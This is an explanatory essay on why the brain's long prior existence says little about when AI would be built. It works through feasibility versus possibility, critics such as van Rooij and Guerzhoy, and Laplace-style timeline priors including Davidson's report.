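# Why the timing of AI breakthroughs does not follow from the long prior existence of brains

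## The objection and what a reader needs to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do what people use their minds for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. One common argument that machines could do all of this starts from the brain. The brain is a physical object that thinks, so no law of nature forbids people from making another one that does. Writers on AI call the brain an existence proof, a real example which shows that a thing is possible without showing how or when people could make it.

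Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, print a conversation in which Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence. He also takes his target from it. A machine will have general intelligence, on his definition, when it has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. (Human-level AI, a system that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, is close to the same idea.)

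*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that because the brain produces intelligence, intelligence is physically possible, and so engineers can "probably eventually" invent a machine that produces it too. The essay supports the last step with similar guesses that came true. Many scientists thought that only living bodies could make the chemicals of life, until Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory in 1828. Even after that, the physicist Lord Kelvin placed the workings of life far beyond the reach of science, but later biologists explained a great deal of them. These examples are fair evidence that engineers will eventually succeed but poor evidence about when, because they include only puzzles that people have already solved. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the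 brain, which he offers as an existence proof for a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has yet discovered.

A reader may answer all of them with a point about time:

> Brains have been around for as long as people have. If they proved that thinking machines are possible, somebody should have built such a machine thousands of years ago. Nobody did, and AI made its great advances only in the last fifteen years or so. So the existence of brains proves nothing about machines.

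The objection has no well-known defender in print, but it is a natural one, and it is worth asking what changed if brains were there as an example all along.

Published critics of the existence proof attack it on other grounds. *The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the existence of a thing does not show that it could have come about in a different way. The post adds that a computer cannot perfectly simulate everything that exists, not even a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The first point has some force. The second is weaker, because a machine could do the tasks that a brain does without tracking every movement of a particular brain.

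Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that nobody can ever build human-level AI. They accept that the brain is physical, but say that a computer can only run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human being in an open environment, because such a system never settles into the regular patterns a model needs. They add that simulating a brain from physics alone would require specifying the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to an earlier book of theirs, argues that this is at most a practical barrier for current mathematical techniques, and that an intelligent machine may not need a perfect model. The long wait for AI plays no part in this dispute, because if Landgrebe and Smith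 are right, the barrier was the same in ancient Egypt as it is now.

People who rely on the existence proof do not usually infer a date from it either. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalls an early DeepMind program that was learning the video game Pong and could not win a point for months. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early, but he did not question the evidence from brains.

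### The time scale

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). The other relevant dates are much closer together, and those before 1940 are approximate.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| More than 500 million years ago | Animals with nervous systems appear |
| About 300,000 years ago | The oldest known fossils of modern humans, *Homo sapiens* |
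| About 5,000 years ago | People begin to write, in Mesopotamia and Egypt |
| 1940s | Engineers build the first electronic computers, among them Colossus in Britain and ENIAC in the United States |
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field of research |
| 2012 | A neural network wins a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2017 | Researchers at Google publish the transformer, a network design that handles text especially well |
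| 2018 to 2022 | Large language models, networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, grow quickly and reach the public with ChatGPT |

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have had electronic computers for about eighty of them. Even if human history starts with writing, the share is under two per cent. So for almost all of the thousands of years the objector cites, nobody had a computer. The 2012 result came about two-thirds of a century after ENIAC, and that delay still needs an explanation other than the absence of computers.

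People who knew the subject well also misjudged the timing. Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, expected a machine that could think as well as a person by the year 2000. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Turing estimated the work would take sixty programmers fifty years, or 3,000 programmer-years. That is little compared with many software systems today. Turing was sure that such a machine was possible, but this did not help him predict when it would be built.

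### What AI can do in late 2026

A single large language model can now discuss most subjects, write and fix computer programs, and solve hard mathematics problems. Hassabis and Manyika report that Google's Deep Think model reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Specialised systems have surpassed people in narrower fields. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and its AlphaFold predicts protein shapes in seconds.

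People disagree about how far such results amount to general ability, and about the tests themselves. The best systems scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software that a program has to fix. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct answers. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Rejecting correct answers makes models look worse than they are, while memorized solutions make them look better. Landgrebe and Smith treat such audits as a reason to doubt that test scores show general intelligence, but they grant that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully.

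At the start of 2026, Hassabis, one of the people building AI, did not claim that it had reached human level. He thought it still lacked the creativity to pose a deep new question in mathematics, which he thinks is much harder than answering one. He also thought it lacked consistency, since a system that solved Olympiad problems could still get elementary mathematics wrong when someone worded the question differently. Lists of such limits go out of date quickly. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) warned in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that many of their own statements about the limits of AI might be out of date within a year or two.

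### How a machine learns to tell a 0 from a 1

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections.

For example, a program might have to decide whether a scanned handwritten digit is a 0 or a 1. The computer stores the scan, a grid of 28 by 28 dots, as 784 numbers, each between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (solid ink).

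The smallest program that can do this has one unit with a connection to every dot. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is simply a number. The unit multiplies the value of each dot (x) by the weight of its connection (w) and adds up the 784 products to get a total, s. A fixed formula then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here p is the program's confidence that the digit is a 1. At the start every weight is 0, so s is 0 and p is 0.5, which is no better than a guess.

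Now somebody supplies pictures together with the right answers, writing y = 1 for a picture of a 1 and y = 0 for a picture of a 0. After each picture the program changes every weight by a small amount:

new w = old w + 0.1 × (y − p) × x

Suppose the first picture is a 1 whose stroke covers 40 dots in solid ink. The confidence was 0.5 and should have been 1, so the weights of those 40 dots each rise by 0.05. The blank dots have x = 0, so their weights do not change. If the same picture appears again, s is 40 × 0.05 = 2 and p is about 0.88. Suppose the next picture is instead a 0, a ring of ink that misses those 40 dots. The confidence is again 0.5, but the right answer is now 0, so the weights under the ring fall to −0.05. After a few thousand pictures, the weights form a rough map, positive down the middle and negative around the ring, and the program can sort most new digits even though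 no programmer wrote a rule about strokes or rings.

This repeated adjustment of the weights to reduce errors is called training, and the pictures and their answers are the training data. The method is everything someone had to think of: the formula for p, the rule for changing the weights, the way the units connect, and the mathematics behind them.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it does each second, written FLOP/s. In the example, finding s takes 784 multiplications and about as many additions, and changing the weights takes roughly the same again, for a total of about 3,100 FLOP per picture. Showing ten thousand pictures ten times each therefore takes about 310 million FLOP. A laptop can do that in about a second or less,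 while a person with pencil and paper, doing one operation per second day and night, would need about ten years.

Adding a row of 30 units between the dots and the final unit makes a small network. Each of the 30 receives the whole picture, and the final unit receives only their 30 outputs, which gives the program 23,550 weights. The network can pick up combinations of marks that a single unit misses. The program must also calculate how much each inner weight contributed to the final error, and training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each picture. The total for the same training data rises to about 14 billion FLOP, or some 450 years of pencil work. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such rows, or layers, one after another. Leech and colleagues estimate that the best systems of the early 2020s had billions to trillions of weights.

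### Hardware, data and method

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Compute comes from hardware, the physical machines, and "method" here covers what they call algorithms. They add human skill as a fourth ingredient, because people have to produce and combine the other three.

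The digit program fails if any one of the three is missing. Without a computer, training it would take someone a decade by hand. Without pictures and answers, the program has no errors to correct. If nobody has thought of a rule for changing the weights, they stay at 0 and the program keeps guessing, however fast the computer or large the set of pictures. Up to a point, more of one input can make up for less of another, though no amount of data can replace the computer. Sastry and colleagues note, for example, that a better method gets more ability out of the same investment.

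Each input has its own history, and Leech and colleagues draw on all three to explain why neural networks took decades to become the leading approach. AlphaFold shows on a smaller scale how such a wait can end. A protein is a long chain that folds itself into a particular shape, and biologists had been trying to predict these shapes for fifty years. In a living body, the chains fold within milliseconds. In the talk that McDowell published, Hassabis reasons from this much as others reason from the brain. He argues that because physical processes already fold proteins, there must be some pattern that a network could learn. Proteins had been folding for billions of years before anyone could act on that idea. His team at DeepMind had a database of about 150,000 known structures, which laboratories had worked out over decades. Most people in the field expected to wait at least another ten or twenty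 years for enough data and the right algorithms, but the team succeeded with the existing data by using every technique they knew.

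## Possible in principle, feasible at a date, and actually built

The objection from the long wait treats three different facts about an invention as one. An invention is possible in principle if no law of nature rules it out. It is feasible at a date if people could make it with the knowledge, materials, tools and money available then. The third fact is whether people have actually built it. Anything people have built was feasible when they built it, and anything feasible is possible in principle. But an invention can be possible in principle without being feasible at a given date, and feasible without being built.

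Aircraft were possible in principle in 1850, since air flowed over a wing then as it does now, but they were not feasible because no engine of the time produced enough power for its weight. William Henson had patented a steam-driven passenger aeroplane in 1842, but his large model could not sustain flight.

For a Moon landing in 1900, a short calculation shows the size of the gap. A rocket gains speed by throwing gas out behind it, and the formula that links its speed to its fuel is

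m₀ / m₁ = e^(v/u)

Here m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ the mass left when the fuel has gone, v the speed gained and u the speed of the escaping gas. A rocket must gain about 11 kilometres per second to leave the Earth. Gas left the gunpowder rockets of 1900 at very roughly 1 kilometre per second, so each tonne sent to the Moon would have needed about 60,000 tonnes on the launch pad, ignoring air resistance and the fuel needed to land and return. Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives a gas speed of about 4 kilometres per second, which reduces this to about 16 tonnes. The upper stages of the rocket that took people to the Moon in 1969 burned liquid hydrogen. James Dewar had first made it in 1898, and in 1900 it was still a laboratory rarity.

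People also do not always build what is feasible. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody went back for the rest of the century. Governments still had the money and the engineers but chose to use them for other things.

Something is "feasible at a date" only if people could make it from what they already know and have at that date, with ordinary time for construction. A rich government in 1900 could have started the seventy years of research that led to the Moon landing. If that made the landing feasible in 1900, nearly everything possible would have been feasible at every date, and the term would be useless. The boundary is blurred, but a thinking machine was clearly not feasible in the Bronze Age.

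*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's joke about the difference between the two ideas: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread."

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection depends on four claims:

1. Brains produce intelligence by physical processes.
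2. What a physical process does in nature, people can in principle build something to do.
3. What people can in principle build, they build soon after an example is available.
4. Brains were always available, yet no thinking machine appeared before the twentieth century.

Claims (1) and (2) imply that people can in principle build a thinking machine. Since brains were always available, (3) then implies that somebody built one early in human history. But according to (4), nobody did, so the four claims cannot all be true. The objector rejects (2), the copying premise, keeps the other three, and concludes that brains prove nothing about machines.

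That choice is logically consistent, but so is giving up (3), the speed premise. The history in (4) is not in doubt, so a reader who also accepts that brains are physical has to decide which of those two premises is weaker.

The copying premise is fairly modest. It includes no date or cost estimate, and it concerns what a process does, so it does not require anyone to recreate a particular object along with its history. David Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence is biological reproduction. A pregnancy turns ordinary food into a brain, so no law of nature forbids assembling a brain from common materials. Anyone who denies the copying premise must explain what would stop engineers from ever doing, by any means, what growing cells already do.

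The speed premise is much bolder, because it applies to everything that people could ever make and sets a deadline for all of it. A sceptic in 1900 could have used it like this:

> Birds fly by physical processes. If people can in principle build something, they build it soon after an example is available. Birds have always been available, yet nobody has built a powered flying machine that carries a person. So people cannot in principle build one, and we can't conclude anything about machines from birds.

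This sceptic would have had the facts about birds and machines right, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The reasoning has the same form as the objection about brains, and it led from true facts to a false conclusion, so something in the form is wrong. The fault is in the speed premise rather than the copying premise, because people did build a machine that does what birds do.

People had watched birds for about 300,000 years before powered flight arrived in 1903. If the image-recognition contest of 2012 marks the great advance in AI, the wait for AI was 109 years longer. The objector might reply that "soon" is a loose word and that flight came soon enough. To count flight as soon but not AI, the objector would have to set the limit somewhere within those 109 years, after about 300,000 years of waiting in both cases, and nobody has a reason to put it there.

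Fusion and urea fit the same pattern. The Sun has shone throughout human history, but physicists worked out which nuclear reactions power it only in the 1930s, and the first large artificial release of fusion energy was a bomb test in 1952. Human bodies also made urea long before Wöhler made it in the laboratory.

The speed premise probably seems natural because it is often true of things people have made. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested one in 1949. Once one country has built a device, the tools and materials needed exist somewhere, so the device is feasible at that date and rivals can often build their own within years. The existence of brains doesn't show that the tools to build one exist, because no one used tools to make them.

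### Does every possibility come true in the end?

Philosophers have long discussed a principle related to the speed premise, that every real possibility is realised at some time. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named it the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Someone who raises the objection might try to infer from it that thinking machines, if possible, would have appeared by now.

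The Greek logician Diodorus Cronus, who taught around 300 BC, defined the possible as whatever either is true or will be true. On that definition, if nobody ever builds a thinking machine, one was never possible. His argument for the definition, which the ancients called the Master Argument, has the same form as the objection about brains. He presented three claims that he held could not all be true: that every truth about the past is necessary, that nothing impossible follows from something possible, and that some things are possible although they neither are nor will be true. Diodorus rejected the third claim, but the Stoic Cleanthes rejected the first and his successor Chrysippus rejected the second, so showing that the claims conflict did not settle which one to drop.

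Scholars dispute whether Aristotle accepted the principle. Lovejoy thought that he did not, and one passage supports Lovejoy's reading. In it, Aristotle wrote that a cloak can be cut up even if it wears out before anyone does so. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued that Aristotle nevertheless held a version of the principle, in which no possibility stays unrealised forever. One can reconcile this with the passage by saying that the cloak is a single object with a short life, and that in endless time somebody will cut up some cloak.

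Even if the principle is true, it does not help the objector. "At some time" could mean 3000 BC, 2012 or ten million years from now, and no finite wait can show that a thinking machine will never exist. To derive a contradiction from the historical record, the objector has to add a deadline that the principle does not contain.

AI researchers have also doubted that a machine must eventually be built just because it is possible. Humphrys (1997), in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, accepted that living things are physical systems that machines might copy, but thought people might never build full AI, for mundane reasons. He argued that human intelligence grew out of a rich culture, and that nobody could give millions of robots the room to develop their own, since "the planet is already full". He expected the work to break down around the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species.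 His reason looks weaker now, because large language models learn from text that human culture has already produced, without having to live through it. But it is still consistent to hold that AI is possible and might never be built. Humphrys also treated timing as a separate question, guessing that the field had one or two hundred years left to run and warning that the necessary conceptual breakthroughs were very hard to schedule.

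### Attacks on the existence proof that do not depend on time

Serious critics have attacked the claims that brains are physical and that people can in principle copy what brains do, and Chalmers collects several of their arguments. One starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human thinking cannot consist in following such rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by first knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no guarantee that whatever rules their own brains follow are consistent.

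The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that people handle everyday life without consulting explicit rules, so a program made of such rules would never match them.

Chalmers rejects the argument from Gödel and points out that Penrose and Dreyfus could be right about the brain without ruling out AI. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system but thinks it uses quantum processes no ordinary algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Dreyfus's view leaves room for a machine that does not work by explicit rules, and the program that learned to tell a 0 from a 1 is a small example.

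Some philosophers hold instead that a mind is partly non-physical and that the non-physical part affects what the brain does. If they are right, claim (1) fails, and no one could be sure of building a substitute for the non-physical part. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for non-physical views of consciousness, sees little evidence for this strong version but does not consider the matter settled.

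The most technical attack comes from van Rooij and colleagues. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and they grant that reproducing it is possible in principle. What they deny is that anyone could do it in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer can draw on perfect examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The target is very low. With some reasonable probability, the method has to find a program for which

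Pr(the program's response is human-like) ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more steps than any computer could finish. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable. Their proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 has no fast solution. Like most results of this kind, his depends on a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. The puzzle gives strings of n binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and asks whether some short program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably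 better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect program existed, so the method would quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution. No such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any supposedly human-like AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in an enormous number of situations however good it looks.

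Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points to a gap in this proof. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, which is highly structured; human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof, however, requires the method to handle any data that a computer can quickly generate, including labels produced by a cryptographic scrambling function. Some data of this kind is well known to be unlearnable by any fast method, but it does not follow that human behaviour is too.

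Guerzhoy checks the point by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection used in the 2012 contest. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but a neural network did learn to. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the fact that some network designs suit some kinds of data especially well.

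Some readers who discussed the paper online asked how evolution could have produced a human-like mind if producing one is intractable. This objection is weaker than it looks because evolution took hundreds of millions of years, involved a vast number of animals, and did not have to match a given set of behaviours from examples.

A better reply also starts from the brain. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour, and they intend their theorem to hold even if that algorithm is fast. But if it is, a "method" that ignored the examples and just printed the algorithm would succeed immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but a proof that no fast method exists has to exclude it. The proof can do that only by requiring one method to succeed on many kinds of data besides human behaviour, which is Guerzhoy's complaint. Even so, the algorithm may be extremely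 hard to find.

The arguments from Gödel's theorem, Dreyfus's account of skill and the puzzle about labelled strings do not depend on how long human beings have existed. A reader who finds one of them convincing has a reason to doubt the existence proof, but the thousands of years without AI do not strengthen that reason.

### What "before long" adds

People who expect AI sometimes attach deadlines to the evidence from brains too. Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI of at least human level, and he is unusually open about where time comes in. He calls one of them the emulation argument, where to emulate a brain is to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves:

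1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people can produce AI before long and, absent defeaters, will. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, which he considers cautious compared with other writers' predictions.

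The words "before long" add a forecast to each argument, which would otherwise be a version of the existence proof. The existence of brains does not imply that forecast. If a scribe in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago had learned about evolution and made the evolutionary argument word for word, the forecast of AI within centuries would have been wrong by thousands of years, even though human-level intelligence already existed and had evolved in the same way. The forecast was more reasonable in 2010 because of something that had changed since the scribe's time.

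For emulation, Chalmers does offer evidence of that kind. He cites the steady growth in people's understanding of biological machines and in their ability to simulate them, and sees no sign of a limit. (He also argues that one can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, but this concerns what is possible in principle and gives no date.)

The evolutionary argument is less useful for predicting timing. Chalmers reasons that people should be able to work much faster than evolution because they can plan and it cannot. But if evolution took 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, people working a thousand times faster would still need 500,000 years. To finish in 300 years, they would have to be more than a million times faster. They may well be, but that claim needs an argument based on what engineers can do.

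One of the critics who questioned Chalmers's timing suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, and that evolution might be too complex to imitate. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers said he had been counting on the "centuries time frame" to make his premises plausible. He also gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of this worry about complexity and partly because of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's objection that only creatures lucky enough to have evolved intelligence can ask how easily it evolves.

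Chalmers then sketched a timetable for emulation. He thought that by the end of this century scientists would be able to simulate brain cells very well, along with their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another hundred years for any other structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a further hundred for the body and its surroundings. He called these estimates "seat-of-the-pants" and said they were not science, though he thought them reasonable. They are all guesses about future progress in biology and computing.

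## What the existence of brains and the long wait are evidence for

A weaker form of the objection from the long wait does not need the speed premise. It holds that thousands of years without a thinking machine make it less likely that one is possible, even if they don't prove it impossible. That is correct, and a short calculation shows how much less likely.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable on the first than on the second. The likelihood ratio is the one probability divided by the other, and a person updates a belief by multiplying the old odds by it:

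new odds = old odds × Pr(no machine yet, if AI is possible) / Pr(no machine yet, if AI is impossible)

If AI is impossible, the probability that nobody has built it by a given date is 1. If AI is possible, that probability is 1 − c, where c is the chance that people would have built it by then. The ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore 1 − c, so a wait without AI is evidence against its possibility only to the extent that success was likely during that time.

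Suppose someone in 1900 gives AI a 50% chance of being possible, and that c, the chance that people would have built it by then if it were possible, is 1%. The absence of AI lowers the odds that it is possible from 1 to 1 to 0.99 to 1, which is a belief of about 49.7%. That is a drop of only a quarter of a percentage point, and even 1% is probably too high for a world without electronic computers. To push the belief below 10%, c would have to be above 89%, so the objector would have to argue that people were very likely to build AI before 1900 if it was possible.

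The existence of brains gives a far more extreme likelihood ratio against the hypothesis that no physical system can think. If that hypothesis were true, there would be no thinking brains, so anyone who accepts that brains think by physical processes has to reject it, however many years pass without a thinking machine. But brains would exist whether people were going to build AI in 1900 or in 2100, so the likelihood ratio between those dates is 1, and the existence of brains doesn't favour either.

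### When to start the clock

The value of c is a guess, but one could try to estimate it from the length of the wait. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. His rule assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

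For a run of n failures, the rule puts the chance that the next trial also fails at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these fractions together for the next m years cancels nearly all the terms, and the chance of a first success within those m years comes out as

m / (n + m + 1)

Suppose someone in the year 2000 asks how likely it is that the first thinking machine will be built within 20 years. If they count from 10,000 years ago, n is 10,000 and the answer is 20/10,021, or about 0.2%. If they count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, n is 44 and the answer is 20/65, or about 31%. The answers differ by a factor of about 150, even though both use the same rule and no thinking machine has been built in either period.

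The long clock counts every year of the Bronze Age as an attempt with the same chance of success as 1999. But for nearly all of those 10,000 years, nobody was trying to build a thinking machine or had anything to build it with, so we learn nothing about the odds from the lack of success in those years. The clock that starts in 1956 is better, but 31% is too high for another reason.

Davidson (2021) explains the reason in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers human-level AI that costs no more than a person doing the same work. Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives a 20% chance of such AI by 2036. But the rule also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, although nothing about the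 world has changed.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-year chance based on the record of comparable projects. In one comparison, he lists eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers pursued and finds a median time to completion of 75 years. He considers each comparison weak, but from all of them together he estimates a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. If the first-year chance is 1/N, his preferred setting for how fast failures lower the estimate gives the formula m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table applies both versions to the question asked in 2000.

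| Start of the clock | Failed years by 2000 | Chance by 2020, Laplace's rule | Chance by 2020, first-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1800 | 200 | 9% | 3.9% |
| 1956 | 44 | 31% | 5.5% |

If the chance of success assigned to the first year is realistic, the estimate changes little whether we count years from the Industrial Revolution or from the Dartmouth workshop. Counting from 10,000 years ago, however, still outweighs every other assumption.

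Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also counts trials in two other ways. One counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI as a trial, and the other uses growth in the compute behind the largest systems. A doubling contains about seventy increases of 1%, so a decade of fast growth contains many more trials than a decade of slow growth. With his central estimate of the first-year chance, the probability of success by 2036 is 4% using calendar years, 8% using research and 15% using compute. He combines the three, sets aside some probability for AI being impossible, and arrives at about 8%, with 1% to 18% as a plausible range. The thousands of years before the first computers add no trials under the research and compute measures, because there were no AI researchers and no machines.

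*Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide by Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, describes the calendar-year version as a series of yearly attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, accepted the idea of a series of trials but called the first-trial probability "useless", arguing that nobody can identify a first trial and that its chance of success would have no bearing on later ones anyway. Davidson concedes that a constant chance is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his main model's, because by then all the steps but one might already be complete.

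Another reader, replying to an online summary called *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the estimates put AI too far off. More people ask when AI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number keeps doubling, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last doubling period before AI arrives, so a typical asker should expect AI soon. This argument works only if interest keeps growing until AI arrives, which is part of what the asker wants to know.

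The most serious limitation of Davidson's method, which he lists himself, is that it leaves out how close existing systems have come to the goal. He wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and anyone making a forecast in late 2026 would give a lot of weight to what AI has done since. His calculation remains useful for measuring how much failure alone should count. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364.

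### The failures after 1956

A critic in the 1970s could make a much better case than someone who points to the Bronze Age, because by then people had computers and were trying hard. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

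The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and reported in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step must consider 100,000 plans for a five-step task but 10²⁰ for a twenty-step one, so methods that worked on toy problems became impractical on real ones. In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus had compared the researchers' claims to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. He described a similar pattern of quick success on simple tasks followed by stagnation on harder ones.

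Both critics were largely right about the programs of their time. Whether those failures were evidence against AI in general depends on how likely success had been. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to three views: that AI is easy, with a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years; that it is possible but hard, with a 5% chance; and that it is impossible. By 1976, with no AI, the probability of the easy view has fallen from 33% to 5%, while the hard view has risen to 46% and the impossible view to 49%. The probability that AI is possible has dropped from 67% to 51%, entirely because the easy view has become less likely. Someone who already thought AI was unlikely to be impossible, because brains exist, would mainly have moved from the easy view to the hard one.

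The record also could not show why the programs had failed. They would have stalled in 1973 whether the computers were too slow, the methods were wrong, or no machine could ever do the job. In chess, slow computers were a large part of the reason. Lighthill noted that chess programs played no better than experienced amateurs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. It still searched through possible moves, but it could examine about 200 million positions a second.

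Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about the whole period up to 2020. In his model, anyone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 below about 5% would have to do so mainly because they expected, before research began, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures themselves are too few to justify such a low figure.

### Does evolution's success mean that intelligence is easy?

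Some writers, Chalmers among them, take brains as evidence that intelligence is not very difficult to produce, since evolution managed it without a plan. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this reasoning into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. What is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
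4. What is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do before too long.

They accept (1) and are willing to grant (4). Step (3) needs evidence from outside the argument about how good engineers are at such problems. Chalmers's point that people can plan gives some reason for optimism. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are fairly easy for modern people but hard for evolution.

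Another version of the argument replaces (3) and (4) with a specific plan. Engineers would rerun evolution on a computer, with a program that makes random changes to many simulated brains and keeps the ones that perform best. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do this in one year:

- **Neurons:** There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. If each has the 100,000 neurons (nerve cells) of a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴, and a further factor of ten covers all other animals.
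- **Cost of each:** Simulating one neuron in real time takes between about 1 FLOP/s, for models that lump many neurons together, and about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for very detailed ones.
- **Speed-up:** Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so the simulation would have to run about 10⁹ times faster than life.

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹. The lower one seems to be a mistake, since even the least computationally demanding models give 10³⁴. Either way, the total was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, which would add only about fifteen powers of ten in another century.

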